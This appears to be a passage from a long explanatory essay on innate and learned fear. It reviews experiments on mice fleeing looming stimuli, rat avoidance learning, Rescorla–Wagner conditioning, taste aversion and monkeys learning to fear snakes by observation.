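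Imminence doesn't fully determine the response. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* tested 58 male mice that had never seen a looming stimulus. Some bolted and then froze, while others froze at once. The study traces the two reactions to different pathways through the midbrain. Laboratory mice are also more likely to freeze when they have nowhere to hide. Mice therefore inherit at least two responses and some way of choosing between them, and the choice depends on their surroundings.

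### Smells and sounds

Mice can detect most attacks from the air only by sight, but ground predators leave scents. Zambetti's review of the earlier literature reports that a compound from fox faeces makes rats freeze and keep away, and that rats also avoid a collar a cat has worn. Owl calls don't frighten rats that have no experience of owls. Rats can learn to fear the calls, but no faster than they learn to fear plain tones.

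Zambetti attributes the difference to how well each cue has predicted danger for rats. Foxes mark their territory with urine and faeces, so their scent means that a fox may be near. Owls hunt in silence, so rats don't hear them before an attack. If a cue seldom comes before an attack, natural selection has little opportunity to produce a fear of it, even if the animal that makes it is dangerous.

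### How evolution retunes the circuit

*The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice* (Baier, Reinhard and colleagues, 2025) compares two closely related species of North American deer mouse, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, which lives in dense vegetation, and *Peromyscus polionotus*, which lives in open fields. All the mice came from wild stock but were born in the laboratory, so none had encountered a hawk. Baier and colleagues varied the threat's intensity by making the looming disc darker or paler against its background, and counted how many mice ran.

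| Contrast of the disc | *P. maniculatus* that escaped | *P. polionotus* that escaped |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| 72% | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| 100% | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |

Most mice of both species froze when the disc was faint, and most of both ran when it was black. The species differed mainly at intermediate contrasts, because *P. polionotus* needed about twice the threat intensity to switch from freezing to running. Even with the black disc, 73% of the *P. polionotus* that ran had frozen first.

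Doubling the threshold in the toy model from 10 to 20 has a similar effect, making the mouse run from fewer things and run later. Evidence of 3 per step used to cause an escape but now never does, because the threat level can't rise above 15. Evidence of 6 per step still causes one, but at the fifth step instead of the second.

Baier and colleagues then looked for the part of the circuit that had changed. The change was probably not in the eye, because an unpleasant rising sound produced the same contrast: 12 of 24 *P. maniculatus* escaped from it, but only 1 of 19 *P. polionotus*. The superior colliculus responded to looming in much the same way in both species, but activity in the periaqueductal grey followed running speed in *P. maniculatus* and hardly at all in *P. polionotus*. Artificially activating the periaqueductal grey made *P. maniculatus* speed up and *P. polionotus* slow down.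 When they used a drug to quieten the region in *P. maniculatus*, those mice ran as late as *P. polionotus* did. They still ran, so the brain must have other routes to escape.

Both species can run and freeze, but they inherit different points at which one response replaces the other. Harvard University's *Dash or Freeze* (2025) therefore overstates the difference when it describes the open-field species as programmed to freeze. Running to cover should work well in thick grass, while movement in an open field gives a mouse away. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Baier and colleagues say only that natural selection may have produced the difference. A third species in their comparison, *Peromyscus leucopus*, also runs, so the readiness to freeze probably evolved in the ancestors of *P. polionotus*.

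On islands without predators, evolution can remove much of an animal's wariness. Darwin found the birds of the Galápagos so tame that he pushed a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. In 2014 Cooper, Pyron and Garland compared 66 species of lizard and found that island species let a person come closer before fleeing than mainland species did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. Tameness in adults doesn't by itself show an inherited change, because island animals also have less chance to learn about predators.

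A study of northern quolls, small Australian marsupial carnivores, comes closer to separating innate from learned avoidance. In 2003, conservationists moved some quolls to an island without cats or dingoes. Thirteen generations later, Jolly, Webb and Phillips compared the island population with mainland quolls. Mainland quolls avoided the scents of cats and dingoes, and so did their captive-born offspring, which had never met either animal. This was in effect a deprivation experiment in which the response still appeared. The island quolls showed no aversion, and thirteen generations is a short time to lose an inherited fear. Selection may have favoured quolls that wasted less time on false alarms, though chance could also have played a part because the population had few founders.

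### Mice that do not run

Fear of predators may be less dependable than the textbook cases suggest. In *Contextual modulation and blunted defensive responses to predators*, a 2025 preprint from Berlin, Ritter, Chirich Barreira and colleagues report that many laboratory mice don't avoid a live rat, which can kill and eat them. They tested 36 male mice from three breeding colonies with a looming disc, the smell of a rat, and finally a rat moving freely behind a wire mesh.

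Only 7 of the 36 mice fled from the disc, and none froze. None avoided the side of the box where a rat had been, and some preferred it. About half kept away from the mesh when the rat was behind it, and three preferred to stay close. In a separate experiment, Ritter and colleagues fixed the heads of seven thirsty mice in place on a treadmill and let them walk towards a water spout with a rat's nose just above it. Five of the seven collected water as successfully as before, though most showed changes in their pupils or eye movements, so they had evidently noticed something.

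The figure of 7 of 36 may be misleading. Ritter and colleagues showed each mouse the looming sequence 10 to 14 times and classed the mouse as fleeing or not by its median response. A mouse that fled the first three times and then [learned to ignore the disc] would count as not fleeing.

The disc also expanded more than three times as fast as the standard one used by Yilmaz and Meister, who had found that very fast expansion works less well. However, Ritter and colleagues closely followed published methods that had made other mice flee. The same animals went through all three tests, so they had already seen the disc and smelled rat odor before they met the rat.

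Even so, the preprint is hard to reconcile with the view that innate fear is a fixed reflex. Its mice belonged to the same inbred strain as Yilmaz and Meister's, so genetic differences can't explain much of the gap between the two studies. Handling, housing, earlier experience or the details of the test must matter a great deal. A modest rise in the threshold for escape could explain the gap, since it would stop most mice from running while leaving the whole circuit intact. But unless someone measures the threshold independently, this explanation could fit any number of fleeing mice. Medical Xpress (2018) reports that, for Evans's group, the next question was how past experience affects the threshold.

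### Human infants

Researchers can't raise children in isolation to see what frightens them, so they test infants too young to have learned much. In 1971 Ball and Tronick showed infants between two and eleven weeks old a shadow that expanded as if an object were about to hit them. The infants pulled their heads back and raised their arms, but not when the object seemed about to miss them. Albert Yonas and colleagues later argued that the infants might have been following the shadow's upper edge with their eyes, which would tip their heads back even if they sensed no danger.

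The visual cliff experiment also leaves open whether human infants need experience to avoid a drop. Gibson and Walk (1960) built a glass-topped table with a patterned surface directly under the glass on one side and far below it on the other. They tested 36 infants aged 6 to 14 months. Of the 27 who left the central board, all crawled onto the shallow side at least once and only three crawled over the apparent drop. Chicks and young goats avoided the drop when less than a day old, which is good evidence that those species need no experience of falling. But the human infants had to be able to crawl to take the test, and by then they had months of experience.

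Joseph Campos and colleagues avoided this problem by lowering infants over the deep side and measuring their heart rates. Heart rate tended to slow in infants who could not yet crawl, which usually indicates interest. It rose in infants who had experience crawling, and in some who could not crawl but had practised moving about in a wheeled walker. Infants may therefore see the drop long before they fear it, and the fear may depend on experience of moving around. That experience need not include a fall, so wariness of heights could still count as innate under the narrow definition.

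Studies of infants' responses to snakes and spiders have to rely on even less direct signs. In 2017 Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues found that six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of spiders than of flowers, and more at pictures of snakes than of fish. Few six-month-olds have had a bad experience with either a snake or a spider. But pupils widen with any kind of arousal, including curiosity, and a spider differs from a flower in many ways besides being dangerous. Hoehl and colleagues interpret the result as a readiness to develop a fear, and many psychologists interpret the experiments on monkeys and snakes the same way.

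## How fear and avoidance are learned from experience

An animal predisposed to a fear still needs some experience to develop it. Psychologists have mostly studied this process through Pavlovian conditioning. In the usual experiment, a rat hears a tone in a small chamber and receives a shock as the tone ends. The next day, the experimenters play the tone in a different chamber and measure how long the rat freezes. *Conditional and unconditional components of aversively motivated freezing, flight and darting* points out that fear largely limits an animal to its inherited defensive responses, so researchers can infer fear from behaviour they already know.

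### Learning from surprise

An animal may not connect a cue with a shock even when the two occur close together. If a light already predicts a shock, and experimenters then present the light together with a tone before each shock, animals learn little about the tone, even though a shock follows it every time. This effect, called blocking, disproved theorists' long-held assumption that occurring close together was enough.

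Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this in 1972 with a rule in which animals learn only when something surprises them:

change in prediction = learning rate × (what happened − what was predicted)

In one example, a shock has a value of 100, no shock has a value of 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. A rat that has never heard the tone starts with a prediction of 0.

| Trial | Predicted | Happened | Gap | Change | New prediction |
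|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 | +50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 | +25 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 100 | 25 | +12.5 | 87.5 |

The rat learns less on each trial because each shock surprises it less. If the tone then sounds without a shock, the gap is −87.5 and the prediction falls to about 44. More trials without a shock bring the prediction close to zero, which is how the rule accounts for extinction.

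When several cues occur together, the rat's prediction is the sum of what each one predicts. This explains blocking, because if the light already predicts 100, a shock after the light and tone together is fully predicted and the tone gains no value. The rule also allows a cue to predict safety. If the light predicts 100 but no shock comes when a whistle accompanies it, the whistle's value falls below zero. Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo found something similar in dogs, which jumped a barrier more after a tone that had come before shocks and less after a tone that had signalled their absence.

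The rule has well-known failures, but Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015) say in *Avoidance learning* that it has great predictive value. It has the same form as the rule in Lindström and colleagues' simulation, except that the simulated animals learned about options they had chosen, while the rat here learns about a tone it can't control.

The 100 in the example is an assumption, and the rule doesn't explain why a shock should count as 100 and a soft click as 0. If a click followed the tone instead, the rat might learn to expect the click, but its prediction of harm would stay at zero. Conditioning can make the cues before a bad event seem bad too, but some event has to be bad already, as the loud noise was for Albert.

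The rule also doesn't specify how the animal will respond to its prediction. Fanselow notes that rats jump and squeal when shocked, whereas a cue that predicts the shock, such as a tone, mainly makes them freeze. The prediction of pain activates a different response from pain itself, though rats inherit both.

### What rewards an animal when nothing happens?

A rat in a conditioning chamber can do nothing about the shock, but in an avoidance experiment it can prevent the shock by acting in time, for example by running to the other side of the box when it hears a warning tone. Animals can learn to do this, and *Safety out of control*, a 2016 review of dopamine's role in defence, describes how early theorists of avoidance struggled to explain why. If the rat runs, no shock comes, but shocks are absent nearly all the time, so why should this particular absence reward running?

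Vladimir Bekhterev trained dogs to lift a leg at a signal that came before a shock, and he treated this avoidance as a simple Pavlovian reflex. But Pavlov's dogs got their food whether or not they salivated, whereas an animal in an avoidance experiment can prevent the shock by responding. One possible explanation is that the dog lifts its leg to prevent the shock. Behaviourists disliked this explanation because it relied on an event that had not occurred.

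According to Orval Mowrer's two-factor theory, from the mid-twentieth century, the animal first comes to fear the tone through Pavlovian conditioning. It then learns by trial and error to do whatever ends the tone, because the drop in fear rewards the action. On this theory, the rat runs to get away from the tone, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

In the earlier example, the tone predicts 87.5 units of harm after three shocks. If the rat runs and the tone stops, the predicted harm falls to zero, so the rat's situation improves by 87.5 units. The absence of a shock could therefore reward the rat, because the rat was expecting something worse. *Safety out of control* draws on the two-factor theory to explain why dopamine, a chemical usually linked with reward, is involved in aversive learning. Drugs that block dopamine do interfere with avoidance learning.

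The theory has trouble explaining avoidance when fear seems to be absent. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Richard Solomon's group, in which dogs learned to jump a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then switched off the shock device for good and kept sounding the buzzer, which should have extinguished the dogs' fear, but the dogs kept jumping for a long time. In other experiments, rats learned to avoid shocks that came at fixed intervals with no warning signal. Defenders of the theory replied that the passage of time could itself become a frightening cue. That is possible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because defenders can always propose some hidden cue.

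Martin Seligman and James Johnston explained the behavior of Solomon's dogs by what the dogs expected. A dog that jumps at every buzzer never finds out what would happen if it stayed, so it keeps expecting that staying would bring a shock. If this is right, preventing the jump should weaken avoidance, since the dog would then discover that no shock follows the buzzer. Studies that blocked the escape response have found that avoidance usually declines afterwards. Seligman and Johnston also had to assume that animals prefer no shock to a shock, so their theory still needs an inherited aversion to shock.

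Animals may not always need a reward to learn avoidance either. Krypotos's group showed people one shape that was always followed by a shock and another that never was. They then removed the electrodes and gave a reaction-time task, in which people were faster to avoid the shape paired with shocks than to approach it. Their responses could not remove the shape or prevent a shock, so fear conditioning alone had apparently created a tendency to avoid the shape. Even so, Mowrer's basic idea still guides research on avoidance, according to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, a 2026 review.

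### Bolles and the owl that gives no warning

Robert Bolles thought this line of research had little to do with how wild animals stay alive. "No owl hoots or whistles 5 seconds before pouncing on a mouse," he wrote in 1970. He also argued that an owl would not attack the same mouse often enough for the mouse to learn what to do. Bolles concluded that animals survive because they have effective innate reactions to new or sudden stimuli.

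In Bolles's theory, a frightened animal stops trying things out and uses a small set of inherited responses, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, which he called species-specific defence reactions. The animal doesn't have to learn to run, though it may have to learn that a cue predicts something bad.

Experiments on different escape responses support Bolles. Rats quickly learn to avoid shock by running in a wheel, but are much slower to learn to do so by rearing up on the same wheel. A general learner with a reward for avoiding shock should manage either response, provided it tried both equally often. Bolles thought that a frightened rat first tries its natural defences. If running and freezing both lead to more shocks, the shocks suppress them, and the rat can then try something else.

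His theory doesn't make clear how frightened an animal must be before its behaviour narrows. It also doesn't easily explain why rats learn to press a bar faster when pressing it gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock. If rewards did not shape avoidance, access to safety should make no difference.

Some rats do badly at avoidance tasks because they freeze instead of crossing the box. *Reducing shock imminence eliminates poor avoidance in rats* (2020) reports that when the warning signal was extended to 240 seconds, every rat in four separate groups learned to cross, some in fewer than 30 trials. Early in training, the rats froze for over 60% of the signal. Once they had learned, they usually crossed within 15 seconds. Control rats heard the signal but could not cancel the shock by crossing, and they crossed far less often. This suggests that rats can learn avoidance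 from its consequences if the danger isn't too close, which fits the predatory imminence continuum.

Bolles's argument also changed what researchers studied. *Avoidance*, a 2016 editorial, explains that many researchers came to see ordinary avoidance tasks as measuring defensive reflexes and turned to freezing and startle, which gave clearer evidence of fear. Krypotos and colleagues note that interest in avoidance learning declined after the 1970s and has only recently recovered.

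### Fanselow's reply

Fanselow agrees with Bolles that defensive responses are inherited, but thinks animals learn which dangers to use them against, through conditioning that can take only one trial. In the Rescorla–Wagner example, with a learning rate of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the rat's prediction would rise from 0 to 90 after a single shock.

He also argues that a genome would need far more information to describe every possible threat in all its variations than to build one system that learns quickly. This is a reasonable argument against an inherited catalogue of predators, but it is weaker against an inherited response to a simple cue that many predators share, such as a dark shape expanding overhead.

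Rats shocked on arrival in a box don't freeze, and this finding led Fanselow to his "myth of the first time". Part of his complaint is that psychologists have standard controls to show that an animal learned its response to a cue, such as presenting the same cue and shock unpaired, but hardly any agreed controls to show that a response was innate. They often rely on the response having appeared at the first encounter, but an animal may be learning during that encounter.

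Fanselow suggests that this is why rats freeze at cats. He compares it with imprinting, in which a young bird quickly connects an object's appearance with its movement, and then follows the object. A rat might connect a cat's features in the same way, until the sight of the cat as a whole frightens it. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region that helps combine features into a whole, makes rats freeze less both at cats and in places where they have received shocks.

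This evidence fits Fanselow's account, but as with the Lego robot, it doesn't show what made the encounter bad, since the cat did not hurt the rat. The looming disc is harder for his account to explain, because mice ran from it within a second and nothing painful had come before or after it. Yilmaz and Meister also used comparison discs, the sort of control Fanselow finds missing elsewhere.

### Rats, an artificial owl and a tone

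A group at the University of Washington tested Bolles's complaint in *Ecological analysis of Pavlovian fear conditioning in rats* (*Communications Biology*, 2022). Hungry rats left a nest through an automatic gate and crossed an open arena to fetch a large food pellet. They practised for several days before anything bad happened.

On the day of the attack, the pellet lay 125 centimetres from the nest. For three of the four groups, a tone began five seconds before the gate opened and continued until the rat came within 25 centimetres of the pellet. At that point the rat received a shock to the back of its neck, or a lifelike great horned owl lunged at it from behind a curtain, or both. When the rat got both, the shock came a tenth of a second after the owl. The researchers shocked the neck, through wires under the skin, because a predator is unlikely to attack a rat's feet.

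Every rat fled to the nest. The next day, the researchers let the rats forage in silence, then played the tone for a minute whenever a rat came near the pellet.

| Group | Rats | Slow to fetch food the next day, before any tone | Response to the tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, then shock | 16 | No | Most took the pellet |
| Tone, then owl | 8 | No | Most took the pellet |
| Tone, then owl and shock | 14 | Yes | Most fled |
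| Owl and shock, no tone | 16 | Yes | Most fled |

The rats in the last group had never heard the tone, yet they ran from it, much like the rats that had heard it before the owl and shock. The rats for which the tone had predicted a shock alone mostly ignored it, although this pairing normally produces fear in a conditioning chamber.

The researchers concluded that an attack by an owl had sensitised the rats. In sensitisation, a frightening event makes an animal more reactive in general, so it may flee from a harmless sound it has never connected with danger. This could help a rat after a narrow escape.

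One way to picture the change is as a lower escape threshold. In the earlier toy model, the threshold was 10, and weak evidence of 1 per step never made the animal run. If an attack lowered the threshold to 3, the same evidence would make the animal run at the fifth step, even if it had learned nothing about the source of the evidence.

The researchers also checked whether they had missed any conditioning. They played the tone to eight more rats inside the nest, but these did not freeze reliably, even after three pairings of tone and shock. The length of the tone before the shock made no difference. In an ordinary conditioning chamber, however, rats froze at the tone the day after a single pairing with the same neck shock. Hungry rats froze for about 52% of the tone and well-fed rats for about 46%. So the neck shock could produce conditioning, and hunger had not prevented it.

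### What the reviewers doubted

eLife published three reviews of an earlier version of the paper. One reviewer pointed out that a rat that shows no fear may still have learned, since its heart rate or breathing might have changed at the tone while it went on to take the food. The researchers added this to the paper as a limitation. They also ran the test in an ordinary chamber, as the same reviewer had asked.

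That reviewer also thought that the owl-and-shock rats might have quickly learned to associate the owl with the pain, which might explain why they fled along more winding paths than rats that received only a shock or saw only an owl. The researchers said this was possible, but that it would not explain why the rats later ran from an unfamiliar tone when no owl was there.

Another reviewer found it hard to tell what a rat would associate with the tone, since it came before an opening gate, food, an owl and a shock. This reviewer also argued that a starving animal has to go back for food even after being hurt, so its return doesn't prove that it learned nothing. A third thought the experiment was closer to inhibitory avoidance, where an animal learns to hold back from an action that led to harm, and found the evidence against Pavlovian conditioning unconvincing. The researchers replied that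 animals in the wild are nearly always pursuing some goal, so a purely Pavlovian experiment may have no counterpart in nature.

Before the tone played, the owl-and-shock rats were already slow to fetch food, though nothing bad was happening in the arena that day. They had probably learned to fear the place, and the paper notes that such fear can make animals react to new stimuli there. If so, the rats fled from the tone partly because they associated the arena, not the tone, with the attack. The study is good evidence that one pairing of a tone and a shock doesn't reliably control what a foraging rat does, but it doesn't show that rats in natural settings learn no associations from an attack.

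These results only partly support Bolles. The owl alone made the rats flee as fast as the shock did, which fits his view of innate reactions. But only the owl and shock together made the rats cautious the next day, so their later caution depended on experience as well as on an inherited response to the owl.

### Learning that a danger is harmless

Experience can also suppress an innate fear. Lenzi, Cossell and colleagues (2022), in *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, first looked for conditions under which mice would reliably flee a looming disc. Mice housed alone for two to seven days escaped on 125 of 132 trials, while mice housed in groups of twenty in a large pen escaped on 26 of 45. Mice kept alone in the same kind of pen escaped on 17 of 18, so the drop was due to living in a group rather than to the pen. The group-housed mice that did flee were also slower and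 took about two seconds to start, compared with a quarter of a second for the mice kept alone in the pen.

This may help explain why so few of Ritter and colleagues' mice fled. It also makes the speed of their disc a less likely explanation, because Lenzi and colleagues' isolated mice fled from a disc that also grew several times faster than Yilmaz and Meister's. The comparison doesn't show whether isolation makes mice unusually nervous or living in a group makes them unusually calm. Wild mice live in neither a crowded pen nor a solitary cage, so it's hard to say which figure is closer to normal.

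Lenzi and colleagues then taught isolated mice to ignore the disc. They put each mouse behind a partition that kept it from the shelter and showed it the looming disc 24 times, 40 seconds apart, gradually increasing the contrast from faint. They then removed the partition and tested the mouse with the full-contrast disc. The trained mice escaped on only 6 of 177 trials. Four mice tested two weeks later did not escape at all.

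The mice still retreated from live crickets, which mice often avoid at first, and fled from a loud noise on 11 of 12 trials. They had therefore learned about the looming disc in particular, rather than becoming fearless in general or learning that this part of the arena was safe.

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can describe part of this if the disc starts with an innate prediction of harm. If each disc without an attack halves that prediction, three discs would bring it from 100 down to 12.5. But the rule also implies that more discs should lead to less fear, and Lenzi and colleagues didn't find this. Some mice saw three extra discs before training and fled from all of them. Those that did so within 12 minutes of training still escaped on 13 of 18 trials afterwards, compared with 4 of 18 for mice that had fled a day earlier and 1 of 30 for mice that saw no extra discs.

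Lenzi and colleagues infer that a recent escape prevents mice from learning that the disc is harmless. They suggest that escaping leaves the mouse in a temporary state in which it runs more readily, which sounds closer to the sensitisation of the rats that met the owl than to the avoidance learned by Solomon's dogs. By running away, the dogs never found out what would have happened if they had stayed, but the mice that ran before training could not run during it, so they had the same chance as the others to learn about the disc.

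### The circuit that suppresses escape

In *Overwriting an instinct*, Mederos, Blakely and colleagues (2025) traced how this learning changes the brain. They adapted Lenzi and colleagues' procedure and used light to silence parts of the mouse brain at different times. The cortical areas they studied lie beside the primary visual cortex and process what the animal sees in relation to its surroundings and past experience.

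Silencing these areas in untrained mice had no effect on escape, as expected if the midbrain circuit can produce it without the cortex. Silencing them during training prevented the mice from learning to ignore the disc, but mice that had already learned to ignore it went on doing so when the areas were silenced. The cortex was therefore necessary for learning, but the memory must have been stored somewhere else.

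Mederos and colleagues found that the mice's learned ability to ignore the disc depends on the ventrolateral geniculate nucleus (vLGN), a group of mostly inhibitory neurons that receives signals from the eye and the visual cortex and can inhibit the superior colliculus. When the researchers silenced the vLGN in trained mice, the mice began to flee again. When the silencing stopped, the mice immediately went back to ignoring the disc.

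That result alone is not conclusive, because silencing the vLGN might make any mouse more fearful, whether or not it had stored a memory there. *Flexible inhibitory control of visually evoked defensive behavior*, a 2021 study, found that suppressing the vLGN in mice without this training raised their escape rate in response to a faint disc from 37% to 82% and made them spend more time in the shelter.

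Mederos and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting only the vLGN neurons that receive signals from the cortical areas needed for learning. Destroying these neurons before training impaired the learning, while destroying a larger group connected to the primary visual cortex did not. Activating the targeted neurons stopped mice from fleeing the disc even without training.

Recordings showed how training changes the neurons. Before training, other inhibitory cells, probably including neighbours in the vLGN, suppress these neurons. During training, signals from the cortex and the eye probably cause the neurons to release endocannabinoids, chemicals made by the brain that act on the same receptors as cannabis. The endocannabinoids travel back to the connections from the inhibitory cells and weaken them for a long time. The neurons then respond more strongly to a looming disc and inhibit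 the circuit that would otherwise start an escape.

Experiments with drugs supported each step. Mice learned poorly when Mederos and colleagues blocked either the production of endocannabinoids in the vLGN or their receptors. Blocking production did not change how untrained mice responded to the disc, so it had not simply made the mice more frightened. A drug that activated the receptors stopped untrained mice from fleeing.

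The mouse thus keeps its inherited escape circuit but learns to suppress it. This makes it hard to tell from an adult animal's behavior what it inherited. A mouse seeing a looming disc for the first time runs, while one that has learned to ignore the disc keeps exploring, but both may have the same escape circuit.

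## Inherited learning biases and learning from others

In the Rescorla–Wagner rule, any cue can come to predict any event. Early learning theorists, including Pavlov, assumed that animals would learn every pairing about equally easily if the cues were equally noticeable. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling published a rat experiment that made this hard to believe.

### Taste and sickness, light and shock

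The rats drank water with a mild saccharin flavour, and their licking also set off a light and a noise. Some of the rats then received a shock, while others became ill, for example from X-rays. Later the rats had the sweet taste and the "bright, noisy water" separately. Garcia (1981) gives the result:

| What followed the drinking | Avoided sweet water | Avoided bright, noisy water |
|---|---|---|
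| Shock | No | Yes |
| Illness | Yes | No |

The Rescorla–Wagner rule can't fit the results from both groups of rats, because its learning rate is the product of two numbers, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for how strong the event is. The ill rats learned more about the taste than about the light and noise, so the taste must have the higher number for noticeability. But then the shocked rats should also have learned more about the taste, and they learned less. Fitting both groups requires a separate learning rate for each pairing of cue and event.

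Several journals rejected the paper. Garcia recalls one referee who objected that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a punishment. His group repeated the experiment with food pellets that differed in size or taste. Shock made rats avoid pellets of a particular size but not a particular taste, and illness had the opposite effect.

*The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a retrospective, points out that the original experiment lacked important controls, which later research supplied. For instance, illness might make rats wary of any flavour, even one unrelated to the illness. The rats might also have learned earlier in life that sickness usually comes from food. Gemberling and Domjan weakened this second explanation in 1982 by finding a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, using floor texture instead of light and noise.

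### Preparedness

The psychologist Martin Seligman described rats as prepared to connect tastes with illness, and in 1971 he applied the idea to human phobias. Many people have phobias of snakes, spiders or heights, but few have phobias of hammers or electrical outlets, which also hurt people. Seligman proposed that natural selection had prepared primates to learn to fear things that repeatedly threatened their ancestors. He predicted that such fears would need very little experience, often a single episode, and would fade slowly.

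An animal would not have to inherit much for this to work. Suppose a monkey fears an object once its prediction of harm reaches 50 out of 100. One bad experience is enough at a learning rate of 0.5, while it takes twenty at a rate of 0.035. A monkey with the higher rate for snakes and the lower one for flowers starts life afraid of neither. But it needs some inherited way to tell snakes from flowers in order to apply the right rate.

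*Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Öhman and Mineka, 2001) explains why an animal might do better to inherit a readiness to learn fears than the fears themselves. Dangers vary by place and change over time, and some predators specialise in other prey. An animal born afraid of every predator would needlessly avoid good feeding grounds.

### Monkeys that learn to fear snakes

Rhesus monkeys that grew up in the wild in India are intensely afraid of snakes, but those raised in a Wisconsin laboratory are not. In the 1980s, Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues suspected that the wild monkeys had learned the fear from each other, because few monkeys would survive a cobra's attack and learn from it. Watching others is one way around this lethality problem.

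In one experiment, laboratory-reared monkeys watched a wild-reared monkey (the "model") behave fearfully near real and toy snakes, and calmly near wooden blocks. The observers quickly became almost as frightened of snakes as the model was, and watching for more than about eight minutes did not increase their fear. Whether they knew the model made no difference. Three months later the fear had not weakened, although the observers had seen no snakes in the meantime.

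Monkeys can learn to fear snakes by watching other monkeys, but perhaps they would learn to fear anything that frightened another monkey. A fair test would have to show observers equal fear of snakes and flowers, because the more frightened the model is, the more frightened the observer becomes. Live models can't be used for this because wild-reared monkeys aren't afraid of flowers.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) avoided the difficulty by using edited videos. They filmed two monkeys reacting to a live snake and a very large toy one. They then edited the film to replace these snakes with smaller toy snakes on one set of tapes and brightly coloured artificial flowers on the other. The monkeys' behaviour was identical on both sets.

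Each of 22 laboratory-reared monkeys watched one version over 12 sessions. In the tests, a monkey had to reach over an open box with an object inside to get a treat. Monkeys that had seen the snake version took much longer to reach over a toy snake than over a wooden block, and showed more distress, such as grimacing or backing away. Monkeys that had seen the flower version reached over flowers as readily as over blocks.

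In a second experiment, all 20 monkeys saw both a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit, but the model feared only one of them. Monkeys that watched a model fear the crocodile came to fear it too, but those that watched a model fear the rabbit came to fear neither toy.

### Why the flowers and the rabbit matter

Without the flower group, the experiment would show only that monkeys learn fear from one another. Both groups watched the same frightened animal for the same time, so the difference between them must come from the snakes and the flowers.

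The rabbit group's behaviour is evidence against sensitisation, which affected the rats that had met the artificial owl. If watching a frightened monkey had merely put observers on edge, and this made them avoid a crocodile more readily than a rabbit without connecting either with danger, the rabbit group should have avoided the crocodile too. Those monkeys also saw the crocodile and the model's fear, but on separate trials, and they didn't become afraid of the crocodile. In an earlier experiment with the same design, however, 2 of 13 monkeys that had watched a model fear flowers showed signs of fearing snakes, so the difference between the groups was not absolute.

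Monkeys might also find flowers hard to notice or remember. To test this, Cook and Mineka used the filmed flowers and toy snakes as signals that food was available, and the monkeys learned both signals at similar rates. They could therefore learn about flowers but did not readily learn to fear them, so the bias, as with Garcia's rats, depended on which cue was paired with which outcome. They had never seen a real or toy snake, crocodile, flower or rabbit before, so past experience is unlikely to explain the difference.

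The psychologist Graham Davey objected that the filmed monkeys had been reacting to snakes. If rhesus monkeys react differently to different dangers, the observers may have recognised a reaction to something snake-like, which would make little sense next to a flower. He thought they could have learned to recognise it from older monkeys in the laboratory. Öhman and Mineka reply that nobody has found such a system of signals in rhesus monkeys, and that an inherited one would support their case anyway. The main experiments all come from one team and a few dozen monkeys, which would worry me more if the finding were newer.

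It is also unclear what the monkeys' bias responds to. The toys did not slither, smell or feel slimy, so the cue must be something visible in a still object. Monkeys might inherit a stored likeness of a snake, or only a sensitivity to a simpler feature, such as a winding shape. There is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever hunted rhesus monkeys, and Cook and Mineka suggest that the crocodile result might be a fear of snakes extending to similar animals. They propose testing turtles, reptiles that never preyed on monkeys.

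Monkeys also enter these experiments already tending to be distressed by another monkey's fear. In later work, Mineka and Cook found that all observers were upset when they first saw a frightened model monkey, including those that couldn't see the snake. In later sessions, only the observers that could see the snake stayed fearful. The model's fear apparently stops upsetting observers fairly soon, but by then those that can see the snake have learned to fear it, which can take only one session. The model's fear therefore plays the same role as shock in ordinary conditioning. It is less certain that this distress is innate than that the bias against snakes is, because these monkeys had lived near other monkeys and could have learned what a fearful face means.

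### The fear module

Öhman's group had been looking for similar biases in people since the 1970s. They showed volunteers pictures, followed some of them with an uncomfortable electric shock, and measured how much the volunteers' skin sweated. Then they stopped the shocks and tracked how long the response lasted. The response to a snake or spider persisted through ten further pictures after a single shock, while the response to neutral pictures such as houses did not last that long even after five shocks.

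From this and the monkey work, Öhman and Mineka argue that humans and other mammals have a "fear module", a partly independent system with four features:

- It responds most readily to dangers that recurred during evolution.
- It acts automatically, sometimes before the person is aware of having seen anything.
- Conscious thought has little power to stop it once it starts.
- It has its own brain circuit, centred on the amygdala.

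On this account, a person may stay fairly calm around snakes until something else has frightened them or they have had a bad experience with a snake, because the module doesn't contain a fully formed fear of snakes.

Everyone has heard bad things about snakes, which is a problem for the human experiments. Some experiments address this by comparing snakes with modern dangers, which have a bad reputation but no evolutionary history. Responses to snakes and spiders outlasted responses to electrical outlets in one such experiment and guns in another. Stussi, Brosch and Sander (2015) cite a third experiment as evidence against the module, because responses to guns pointed at the viewer were also slow to fade. Öhman and Mineka answer that pointed guns had alarmed people even before the conditioning began. They add that a strong enough cultural association could also give guns access to the module.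 That may be true, but it makes the theory compatible with responses to guns fading either quickly or slowly.

Davey (1995), in *Preparedness and phobias*, offers expectation as an alternative to a specific evolved association. People who already expect something bad to follow a snake will be slow to give up that expectation when the shocks stop. In an experiment by Tomarken, Mineka and Cook, volunteers saw 72 pictures, each followed at random by a shock, a tone or nothing. Those who were very afraid of snakes or spiders greatly overestimated how often a shock had followed the pictures they feared, but judged the other combinations fairly well. Such expectations could come from stories and parents or from an inherited bias, and experiments on adults can hardly separate the two, although stories about snakes can't explain the results from laboratory monkeys.

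Attention could also explain some of these results. Sweating increases with interest and general arousal as well as fear, and later experiments also found stronger conditioning to some pleasant pictures, such as babies' faces. People may learn faster about anything that matters to them, whether or not it is dangerous.

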